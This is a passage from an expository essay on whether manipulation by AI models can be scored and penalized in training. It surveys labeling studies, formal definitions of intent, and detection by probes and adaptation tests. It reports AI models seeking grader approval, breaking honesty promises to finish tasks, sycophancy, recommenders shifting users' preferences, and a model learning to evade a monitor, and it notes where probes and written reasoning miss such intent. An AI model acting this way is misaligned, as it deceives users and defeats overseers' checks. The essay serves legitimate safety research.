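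The researchers then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with up to 100 per cue. It included borderline cases but no obvious negatives. Two people labeled each reply using written definitions and examples. Measured against their labels, the new judge was 57.3% accurate, not much better than a coin flip, and about 30% of the replies it flagged did not contain the cue.

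The laypeople may have been wrong, so domain experts also labeled a small sample of the harder set. Akbulut and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. They read this as a sign that the judge had learned a more stable, if conservative, idea of the cues than laypeople have, but 0.15 is weak support for that. Their other explanation, that the cues are partly open to interpretation and "lack precise linguistic markers", is more convincing. The hard cases matter most for a penalty, because training would probably remove blatant cues first.

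In manipulation datasets built by other researchers, labelers agree better than this, though still far from perfectly. For *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), students judged whether 4,000 dialogues from film scripts contained manipulation, with three students to each dialogue. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.596), as Wang and colleagues had expected because the judgment is so subjective. All three students gave the same answer on 2,915 dialogues, or 73%.

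While preparing the dataset, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to find manipulative dialogues in a large collection of film scripts. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged only 464 manipulative. Current models would probably do better, but manipulation is uncommon in ordinary conversation, and even a fairly accurate detector can produce more false alarms than hits when the behavior it looks for is rare.

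The film dialogues provide a direct test of whether wording distinguishes manipulation. Wang and colleagues converted each dialogue into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When they plotted the embeddings, the manipulative and non-manipulative dialogues were thoroughly mixed. Their emotional tone was similar too, with joy and anger the most common emotions in both. This is partly because the researchers had chosen dialogues by searching for phrases typical of manipulation and using a classifier to find likely cases, so even the non-manipulative ones tended to resemble manipulation. A better classifier might also find differences that a plot of embeddings hides, but a penalty still has to distinguish between dialogues this similar.

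Agreement was lower in *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), where five students labeled conversations among several people and reached a kappa of 0.429. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to recognize but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Whether an accusation is fair, a denial is true or innocence is feigned depends on what happened before the conversation, which the transcript may not show.

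The wording of an AI reply also may not show whether it is manipulative. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to draw out six "dark patterns", which are designs that steer users against their own intentions. It then compared the labels of three AI judges with those of human annotators. One of the patterns is brand bias, in which a chatbot favors its own maker's products. A reply that calls Llama the best chatbot is brand bias if it comes from Llama, but the same words from a competitor's model are only an opinion. For this pattern, agreement between the AI judges and the human annotators, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.44 and 0.49, depending on the judge.

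Another pattern, user retention, covers attempts to foster a sense of friendship. In one prompt, a user who has had a terrible day and has no one around asks for a friendly chat. Kran and colleagues found this pattern in 77% of the conversations meant to elicit it, but some of those replies may simply have been kind.

Agreement was highest on harmful generation, the pattern least like manipulation, with a kappa of at least 0.90 for every judge. This pattern includes writing a persuasive essay in favor of starvation diets. Such an essay is dangerous, but the user asked for it, so the model hasn't manipulated the user by writing it.

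On sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of the truth, kappa ranged from 0.27 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge to 0.73 with GPT-4o. Gemini's kappa was low even though it matched the human labels on 89% of examples, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Sycophancy was rare in these conversations, so most of the matches were on examples without it.

*Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of AI models as creative writing partners, had the opposite imbalance. Its three authors labeled 24 outputs for five patterns. Their kappa for sycophancy was only 0.111, partly because they marked it as present in almost every output. Kappa averaged 0.387 across the five patterns and was highest for tone policing, at 0.630.

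Labelers seem to agree more when they have more information about the case. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark on how people manipulate information in conversation, had two graduate students label 100 samples with a full packet of evidence about each one. Their kappa was 0.782, well above the figures for labeling from dialogue alone. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ and the sample is small, but it fits the trouble that the *SELF-PERCEPT* students had with accusations and denials. To get labels this consistent, a trainer would need evidence about the user's situation as well as the conversation, and no such evidence exists for most users.

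### Covertness as the signature

Defining manipulation as covert influence could capture every kind of manipulation without a list of tactics. It explains why true reports of plane crashes can manipulate a friend who doesn't realize that someone chose them to prevent a trip. It also explains what is wrong with manipulation. Carroll and colleagues argue that people can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it when they would have wanted to. When persuasion is open, people generally know that someone is trying to change their mind and can argue back.

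The simplest way to measure covertness is to ask users what they noticed. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the answers. Users may be mistaken about what a system does, and even its designers don't fully understand it. The question can also bias the answer, because people tend to say yes when asked whether a particular thing happened. A "no" is hard to interpret as well, since it could mean that there was no manipulation or that the user didn't notice it.

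The surveys in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments show how far users' impressions can be from the truth. The model had been instructed to argue for one side. After the chat, and before learning what the study was about, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether it had given them a balanced and objective perspective. The average rating in public policy was 3.7 under non-explicit steering and 3.5 under explicit steering, and in finance 3.6 and 3.5, all above the midpoint. Participants in these domains also tended to agree that the model's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The balance ratings fell below the midpoint only in health, to about 2.5. Participants there also found the model less helpful and less knowledgeable, so they may have given it low ratings because they thought it was a poor assistant.

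A score based on such ratings would have passed most of these one-sided conversations. It would also have been nearly the same whether or not the model had been told to use manipulative cues.

Carroll and colleagues mention that covertness might be measured by how poorly users understand the way a system works. Few people know how a language model arrives at an answer, so nearly every reply is partly covert by this standard. A user who asks for a soup recipe, for example, doesn't know why the model suggested leeks. Carroll and colleagues observe that many AI systems may already count as covert for this reason. The measure also fails as a training penalty because a user's ignorance of how the model works is the same whichever reply the model sends. The penalty would therefore be equal for every reply and would cancel out in training.

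To affect training, the score would have to measure something that varies between replies, such as whether the reply says openly what it recommends and why. A judge could check that, but the check would miss some manipulation and penalize some good teaching. An assistant could pass by recommending a fund openly and giving real reasons, even if it left out the fees. A good math tutor could fail, because tutors don't announce every simplification and students usually don't know how the tutor chose an example.

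Some manipulation is overt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative and which are hard to miss. Guilt and pressure to conform are among Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues, so a developer who penalized only covert influence would have to drop two cues that the experts had advised keeping.

Some philosophers have tried to save the idea that manipulation must be hidden by requiring only that the manipulator's purpose be hidden. A target may notice the pressure and still misjudge its purpose. This version fits Akbulut and colleagues' experiments well, because participants knew they were discussing a policy with a chatbot but didn't know it had been told to push them toward one side. It still doesn't fit a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because the parent knows exactly what the teenager wants. To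 apply it to a model, a judge would also first have to establish the model's purpose, which the wording of a reply may not reveal.

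## Intent as the test

The two assistants in the savings example differ only in why they send their reply, one to inform the user and the other to earn approval. A manipulation score therefore seems incomplete unless it accounts for intent.

A penalty for manipulation has to depend on which effect the model intended to have on the user. Intent to influence is not enough, since a good math tutor also intends to influence students.

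### Three formal definitions

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent for an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value to the agent of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The agent intends an action if it performs the action, had at least one alternative and expected no alternative to do better. Both assistants meet these conditions, since each sent the reply that best served its own goal.

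The definition of intended *outcomes* is more useful. An agent acted in order to affect an outcome if some alternative action would serve the agent at least as well when that outcome is held fixed at the value the original action would give it. A further condition excludes side effects that gave the agent no reason to act.

Suppose the savings reply leaves the user well informed and earns a rating of 9 out of 10. The only alternative, a disclaimer telling the user to see a financial adviser, teaches them nothing and earns a 4. The informing assistant values only the user's understanding (1 if they understand the fund, 0 if not), and the approval-seeking assistant values only the rating.

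| Assistant | Value of the reply | Value of the disclaimer | Value of the disclaimer if the rating is 9 regardless | Value of the disclaimer if the user understands regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Approval-seeking | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 or 9 |

Once the rating is fixed, the approval-seeking assistant does as well with the disclaimer as with the reply, but the informing assistant still does worse with the disclaimer. Therefore, only the approval-seeking assistant intended to affect the rating, which is the distinction the developer wanted.

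Whether the disclaimer gets a 4 or a 9 depends on why users give high ratings. If they favor a confident tone, guaranteeing that they understand leaves the disclaimer's rating at 4. If they favor replies that taught them something, the guarantee raises its rating to 9, and the approval-seeking assistant intended the user to understand as a means to the rating. An assistant can therefore intend to inform people and stop doing so when informing them no longer improves its ratings.

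Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternative the action is compared with, and a trainer would have to choose that alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both outcomes if the alternative is no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is an equally paid job that would have pleased his parents instead. Similarly, an assistant that values both informing and pleasing the user intends to do both if the alternative is silence, but only to please if the alternative is a blunter reply with the same information.

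Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The agent meets the last condition if it wanted the result, or merely if it passed over actions that it thought were less likely to cause that result. Ashton defends the second, looser version on the grounds that courts use it when they can't observe what a defendant was thinking. For example, someone who aims a loaded gun at a person and fires can hardly deny aiming to harm them.

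In the savings example, the looser version fails because the informing assistant may also foresee that its reply will please the user more than a disclaimer would, and it would then count as intending to win approval. Requiring an actual desire for approval separates the assistants, but only someone who knows what each one wants can apply that test.

One shortcut is to infer the desire from the reward. Carroll and colleagues paraphrase Ashton's last condition as requiring that the result benefit the system, and *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) suggests that an agent rewarded directly for an outcome could plausibly be said to desire it. But if the developer trained both assistants on user ratings, both would count as desiring approval, and intent would be no different from incentive.

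Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent knew were almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) gives a formal definition that requires no knowledge of the actor's utility function, which would suit a trainer. But oblique intent is too broad for a manipulation score, because an honest adviser often knows that the advice will please or upset the listener.

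*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway. This definition gives the same answers as the table. It also fixes a problem in the earlier work, which could count an outcome as intended even if the agent had no power over it, as when a user falls asleep with a video app still running.

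Ward and colleagues' main addition for a trainer is a definition of intent based on behavior alone. The tester holds the outcome fixed in the agent's actual situation and observes whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. Ward and colleagues proved that this definition matches the one based on goals and beliefs if the agent always finds the best action and keeps to an action only while it is strictly better than the alternative.

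### What the trainer would have to know

A tester applying Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition needs the model's goals, the probabilities it assigns to each reply's effects, and a set of alternatives. Ashton's definition requires the model's forecast of the result. The behavioral version doesn't require the goals, but the tester still has to understand the situation the same way the model does. Carroll and colleagues note that a language model's picture of the world is usually implicit and hard to access.

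Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain the difficulty in terms of beliefs, desires and actions in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Knowing two of these often lets someone predict the third, but a trainer directly observes only the actions. The savings reply is equally consistent with an assistant that wants to inform and one that wants approval and believes accurate facts will earn it.

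A model's beliefs may also change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself. A false statement based on such a belief would be a mistake rather than a lie.

Another approach grades the system as a whole. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes an index of how far a system behaves as if it had intentions, with scores for purpose, foresight and three other dimensions, but leaves further validation to future work. Even a validated index would not supply M, because it would give every reply from the same model the same penalty.

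### Reading intent from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge could search it for reasons such as the user's approval. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what rewarding misbehavior does to models, includes instructions for a judge that a developer could adapt. In its test requests, the user claims to be one of the assistant's graders. The judge records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer. A developer needs the same distinction because a model can foresee the user's approval without acting to get it.

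Models do sometimes write such reasons down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. In tests designed to bring out the behavior, two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about their grader in 30–32% of transcripts. They took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained the action without the reasoning.

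Experiments with hints show the same gap. Researchers add a misleading hint to a question, and the model changes its answer to match. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how the written reasoning can stay almost the same and never mention the hint. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A current model needs little written reasoning for a short reply about a fund, so its reasoning may be least informative about the everyday advice that a manipulation penalty is meant to cover.

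Smith and colleagues consider current models' written reasoning a sound source of labels when it includes an explicit statement of intent. But a trainer who relies on it treats every unstated intent as innocent.

The trainer could also ask the model afterward what it meant. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted a word into a reply by Anthropic's Claude and asked whether Claude had intended to say it. Claude typically answered, correctly, that it had not. But the researchers could change this answer by activating the word's concept inside the model. A model's answer about its intent can therefore be wrong even when nothing suggests that it is lying.

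### Reading intent from internal activations

Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property such as deception from a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. A probe scores each reply separately, as a penalty requires, and might detect reasons that the model never writes down.

Højmark and colleagues summarize some of the strongest evidence, which comes from Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, an internal monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore helped cause the behavior, which is close to what the formal definitions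 mean by a reason.

A probe can predict a model's behavior without measuring what causes it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe tracked how committed a model was to its next action with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. But when the researchers pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with a chosen action, the model switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they pushed in a random direction.

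It is also unclear whether models represent deception in a single way that a probe could detect. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes caught deception that models had not put into words, but also cites findings that models may represent different forms of deception differently. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests on ten datasets. It also reports that probes detect intent rather than particular content, which is encouraging for an intent score. However, its default training prompts told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone, so a probe trained this way may have learned to recognize the role rather than the intent.

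To check an intent probe, researchers need replies whose intent they already know. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples of strategic deception, because a reflex can look just like a strategy. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go outside and play. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened.

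Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case with a model that summarized loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The model may have planned to get past the monitor, but they think a reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow. The same question arises for an assistant that learned a reassuring tone from user ratings, and the tone may affect users equally whether it is planned or a reflex.

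### Testing whether behavior adapts

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioral definition on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. The change is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

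In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it, the model refused. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized the instructions at first, or that naming the explosive made it put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. In either case, the added sentence did more than establish that the user already knew how to make the explosive.

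Højmark and colleagues designed a test that avoids some of these problems. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, to instill a belief about what its grader rewards, rather than stating it in the prompt. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the opposite. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing a coding task.

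A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

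The test had to include two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials that gave only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so it was impossible to tell whom they were serving.

This is the best recent evidence that an adaptation test can measure what a model is aiming at, but it covers grader preferences, mostly in coding. Højmark and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other settings, and that in ordinary chat a model might rely on simple habits for satisfying users. The test also requires a lot of training, about 20 million tokens of text for each copy, so a developer could test a few checkpoints this way but not 100,000 individual replies.

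### An adaptation test for the savings reply

An easier test changes the prompt. Suppose the developer samples 200 replies to the savings question, then samples 200 more after telling the model that its reply cannot affect the user's rating. A judge checks whether each reply mentions how much the fund lost in its worst year. In this invented example, 40% of replies mention the loss under the ordinary prompt, and 70% do when the model is told the rating can't change.

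The gap of 30 points is too large to be chance. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it is evidence that the model had been leaving the loss out partly for the sake of the rating. There are other explanations, however:

- Mentioning ratings may have changed the replies, whatever the sentence said about them. The developer can check by telling the model in a third set of prompts that the rating will count as usual.
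- The model may have suspected a test. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user. Here, suspicion could create a gap or hide one.
- The model may have drawn a conclusion about the user, for example that someone who isn't rating the reply wants the blunt version.

Rewording the sentence and adding similar scenarios would help. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a procedure of this kind for the recorded behavior of autonomous systems. The procedure calculates an "intention quotient" and, if the result is inconclusive, generates more scenarios close to the original until it has enough evidence or reaches a preset limit.

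Even in a well-controlled comparison, a difference between the model's replies when the rating matters and when it doesn't is not proof of manipulation. If the replies got sloppier once the rating no longer mattered, then seeking approval had been making the model more careful. The developer still has to judge which set of replies serves the user better, which means evaluating the advice rather than the model's intent.

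Finding no gap proves even less. The model may not have believed the sentence. An approval-seeking model might also keep sending the same reply because every reply is equally good once the rating is fixed. Ward and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assumption. Most importantly, the model may have learned a habit of reassuring people because reassurance earned high ratings, and may continue it without representing the rating at all.

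The 30 points also can't serve directly as M. They measure how the model responds to this question in general, not any particular reply, so a penalty based on them would cancel out in training. A developer could still use the test to compare training methods or to decide against releasing a model.

### Carelessness or function in place of intent

Some philosophers think that manipulation doesn't require the intent to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues cite Baron, who thinks it is enough to pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. Klenk (2024) goes further in *Rethinking Manipulation*, arguing that influence is manipulative if it has a goal and the influencer didn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the person. Klenk once called this carelessness and now calls it indifference, because a manipulator may plan very carefully.

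One of Klenk's examples, taken from Gorin, is a politician who gives voters good arguments only because they are the best way to win. Klenk considers this manipulative, since the politician would drop the arguments if something else worked better. Likewise, the approval-seeking assistant gives the user accurate information but would have given anything else that earned a higher rating.

Klenk suggests measuring indifference by comparing the method someone used with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons. M would then be the distance between the model's reply and a reply written purely to show the user the relevant reasons. In the savings example, both assistants give exactly that ideal reply, so M is zero for both, although one of them is manipulative under Klenk's theory. The measure would work better on replies that leave things out, if someone could write the ideal reply. Klenk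 says this ideal needs to be specified in more detail.

Indifference is no easier to observe than intent. Whether a model gave a reply in order to reveal reasons depends on what caused the reply inside the model, which researchers use probes and adaptation tests to investigate.

A related view focuses on a system's function. Klenk gives the example of a subscription that is hard to cancel, where the design has the function of locking customers in even if no individual intended that. Klenk also points to a related account in *Manipulative Machines* (2022) by Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), also by Klenk, describes how a function can arise without intent. A designer who wants a "good" website lets software test different versions on visitors and automatically adopt whichever works best, and that version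 may exploit people in ways the designer never considered.

Reinforcement learning on user ratings makes a kind of reply more common when users rate it highly. A penalty based on function would depend on why such replies became common. For example, a developer could train one copy of a model on user ratings and another on a check of factual accuracy, then penalize features that spread only in the first copy. The developer would not need access to the model's goals, and the penalty would catch a reassuring tone that has become a habit. But users also reward clear explanations and relevant examples, and the penalty would fall on those too unless someone decided which features were legitimate.

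### The dilemma over including intent

Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Including it requires measuring it, and they found no consensus on how to do that or on how much intent should count. The newer tests have improved the evidence about whole models, but none gives a validated score for a single reply to a user, so M can't be calculated yet.

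A definition of manipulation that omits intent also covers accidents. Carroll and colleagues consider a strict version without intent that still requires an incentive, covertness and harm. During training, a model tries varied behavior, partly at random, and may do something covert and harmful that happens to raise its reward. Under this definition, the model would count as manipulating someone even though it never does so consistently. Ashton likewise doubts that a system exploring at random intends the results.

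Whether a model intended to mislead matters more for blame than for training. If a randomly chosen phrase misleads a user and earns a high rating, the algorithm makes that phrase more likely regardless of intent, so a developer has good reason to penalize even accidental cases before training reinforces them. The bigger problem with ignoring intent is that the two savings replies must then get the same score. A penalty either reduces the reward for the assistant that informed the user or leaves the approval-seeking assistant's reward unchanged.

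## Comparison with what the user would otherwise have thought

A developer who can't tell why a model sent a reply can still ask what difference the reply made. Measuring how far the user moved is a crude answer, since people also change their minds without help, often for the better. A more careful score compares the user's state after the conversation with a baseline, a second state that represents how things would or should have gone:

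M = d(b₁, b)

Here b₁ is the user's state after the conversation, b is the baseline, and d is a distance, such as a difference in percentage points. If the baseline is the user's starting state b₀, this is the earlier score |b₁ − b₀|.

Suppose the savings user, who went from 20% to 50% after reading the reply, would have drifted up to 35% without the assistant, and would have settled on 60% with full information and plenty of time to think. These numbers are invented.

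| Baseline | Share in the risky fund | Distance from the final 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 20% | 30 points |
| Without the assistant | 35% | 15 points |
| After full reflection | 60% | 10 points |

Under the last baseline, the reply counts as counsel because it left the user 10 points from their considered view, when they would have been 25 points away without it. Under the first baseline, the same reply gets a penalty of 30 points.

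Penalizing distance from the baseline also makes the baseline a target, since the penalty favors whichever reply leaves the user closest to it. The first baseline favors a reply that talks the user out of the increase they would have made anyway, the second a reply with no net effect, and the third a reply that moves the user to 60%.

### The user without the AI

The starting state is the easiest baseline to measure, but Carroll and colleagues object that people change even when nobody manipulates them.

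Harms's proposal, which compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, allows for change that would have happened anyway. In 2024 Harms included it in a formula for manipulation, as part of an attempt to define an AI that people can reliably correct:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

The AI's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. P(V | π) is the probability of each set of values V the person might have under policy π. The function sim measures how similar two such distributions are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical. Empowerment is how much the AI increases the person's ability to shape the world according to their values, compared with doing nothing. If the AI takes no power away, the numerator is 1. A similarity of 0.8 then gives a score of 1/0.8 − 1 =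 0.25, and unchanged values give 0.

Harms conceded that this measure penalizes counsel too, and a reader pointed out a second problem. If a propagandist would have won the person over had the AI done nothing, the baseline includes the propagandist's influence, and an AI that protects the person moves them away from the baseline. Harms agreed and added that the AI might manipulate the person on the propagandist's behalf to keep them near the baseline. In the savings example, the drift to 35% might come from a misleading advertisement, and an assistant would lose reward for correcting it.

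Harms suggested making the comparison one short step at a time, against what would happen if the AI did nothing for a minute. The AI could then defend the person, because their values would stay roughly the same during a minute of inaction. But a philosophy lesson would change those values more than a minute of silence would, so the AI would still be penalized for giving counsel. Harms later abandoned the larger formalism because its definition of power could reward an AI for ruining the world, an error separate from the comparison with doing nothing.

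Another reader suggested comparing the AI's influence with the usual amount for the request. Someone who asks to learn philosophy would get a normal lesson, with no special effort to change their mind or keep it the same. Harms thought something like this might work but worried about the details.

A developer could try a version of this comparison during training, because the algorithm already samples many replies to each prompt (say, sixteen). The developer would predict how each reply would affect what the user thinks and penalize those with unusually large effects. This would not penalize ordinary teaching, but it would penalize an exceptionally clear explanation of (a + b)². It would also miss flattery if most of the sixteen replies flattered the user, because flattery would then count as ordinary.

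### An experiment with simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops and tests a penalty based on how users would change without the system. A recommender system picks the items in a user's feed. If a developer trains it to maximize long-term engagement, the training rewards it for shifting users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

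The researchers represented a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and the item the user chose as another list xₜ. Engagement is the product xₜ · uₜ, which is high when the item suits the user. They then calculated how engaging the same items would have been if the user's preferences had changed only in ways the researchers considered safe:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

E is an average over the items users might choose. D is large when people enjoy what they are watching mainly because the recommender has changed their tastes.

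One definition of safe preferences was the user's initial preferences, which the researchers called a very crude choice. The other was the preferences that would result from "natural" change. Ideally, natural change would mean how preferences develop in someone who can see all the available content and fully control how their own tastes change. No such person exists, so the researchers used people who receive random recommendations as a substitute.

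A company can't observe users' preferences directly, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from records of what users had seen and chosen, and to predict how those preferences would change under a different recommender. This required an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

The experiments used simulated users because the inferred preferences could be checked against the true ones only in simulation. Preferences were directions on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Users behaved more predictably around two other directions, 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting their preferences toward either one. The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize an equally weighted sum of engagement under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences.

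| Recommender | Engagement, actual preferences | Engagement, initial preferences | Engagement, natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty achieved the most engagement by driving users into one region of the circle. The items it got them to choose would have had almost no value under their initial preferences, and negative value under the preferences they would have developed naturally. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would probably disagree.

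These results relied on knowing exactly how the simulated users change. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained with their learned model of users instead. Engagement under natural preferences was 4.43 with the penalty and −1.83 without it. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated engagement for the unpenalized one at 1.48, so it predicted that users with their natural preferences would have liked content they would actually have disliked. Correct rankings are enough for a penalty to push in the right direction, but errors this large suggest that a recommender could learn to exploit them.

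The researchers designed the environment to reward manipulation, and they caution that real users are more complicated, partly because people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. The natural baseline is also harder to construct for a chatbot, because random text is a poor substitute for having no assistant, whereas random recommendations are still videos or articles that someone might watch or read.

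### The user after reflection

These baselines all describe what would have happened, which may be no better than what did happen. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) instead uses what the person would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have been shown all the publicly available information relevant to a choice and have had enough time to think, given how hard the choice is. An AI's statement is manipulative if it tends to move the person's behavior further from what they would endorse then, and deceptive if it does the same to their beliefs about some question.

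Semi-ideal conditions don't guarantee that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions. Tarsney doesn't use perfect conditions because nobody can know what a person would think under them, so developers could substitute their own views. Semi-ideal conditions can at least be approximated with real people.

Tarsney also rejects judging statements by whether they lead people to justified beliefs or good choices. An AI following this standard might hide evidence of vaccine side effects to preserve people's justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise. Tarsney doesn't want AI systems to be paternalistic in this way, because somebody would have to decide which beliefs are rational and what is good for people.

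For the savings user, let b* be the share they would endorse after reflection and bₙ the share they would have chosen without the reply. One score that follows Tarsney's idea is the change in distance:

M = d(b₁, b*) − d(bₙ, b*) = 10 − 25 = −15

A negative score means the reply brought the user closer to their considered view. Suppose a different user needs the money next spring and would settle on 10% after reflection. If the reply has the same effect on this user, the score is 40 − 25 = +15. Only this baseline gives good and bad influence opposite signs, and it can do so even when the words and the size of the shift are the same.

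Distance in percentage points is still a rough guide. For the first user, any final share between 35% and 85% counts as an improvement, so a reply that pushed them to 80% would pass. Tarsney's own rule for choices avoids this because it depends on whether the person, after reflection, would consider the new option worse than the one they would otherwise have chosen. The first user might well prefer 35% to 80%, since too much risk can do more harm than too little. But to apply this rule, a trainer would have to know how the user would rank many options, not just which one they would like best.

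The main objection to Tarsney's account is that it depends only on the result of the influence, not the method. On this account, a lie that moves the savings user from 35% to 50% isn't manipulative with respect to that choice, though a developer could separately penalize it as deceptive about whatever question the lie concerned. A guilt trip that had the same effect but left the user's beliefs accurate would escape both penalties. El-Sayed and colleagues, by contrast, hold that deception always bypasses a person's rational decision-making, which makes the process itself harmful.

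Tarsney responds that good influence can also bypass deliberation, as when people follow the advice of someone trustworthy. This is a fair objection to a rule that penalizes all influence that bypasses deliberation, but it doesn't make guilt-tripping acceptable.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on behavior alone cover simple, less dangerous forms of deception as well as strategic ones. Berger would require the system to have something that functions like a belief that a claim is false and a desire for the listener to believe it. That requirement makes sense for finding models that might cause large-scale harm, but a training penalty should cover accidental cases too. It would also bring back the problem of measuring what a model wants.

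A more basic difficulty is that reflection may not lead to a single answer. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes human goals as under-determined and open to manipulation. The order in which the user reads the information about the fund could change their conclusion. They might settle on 40% if they read about market crashes first, and on 70% if they start with long-run returns. Both orders satisfy Tarsney's conditions, but a reply that left the user at 50% would score differently depending on which one is used for the comparison.

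### Asking the user for approval

A simpler standard would be what users say they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answers into account. But platforms may have a financial interest in ignoring the answers, and respecting some users' wishes might be unethical.

Wanting a result also doesn't mean consenting to every way of achieving it. Harms gives the example of someone who, on Monday, wants to want to exercise on Tuesday but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange their brain to make that happen. An AI that considered only the stated goal might manipulate them into wanting to exercise.

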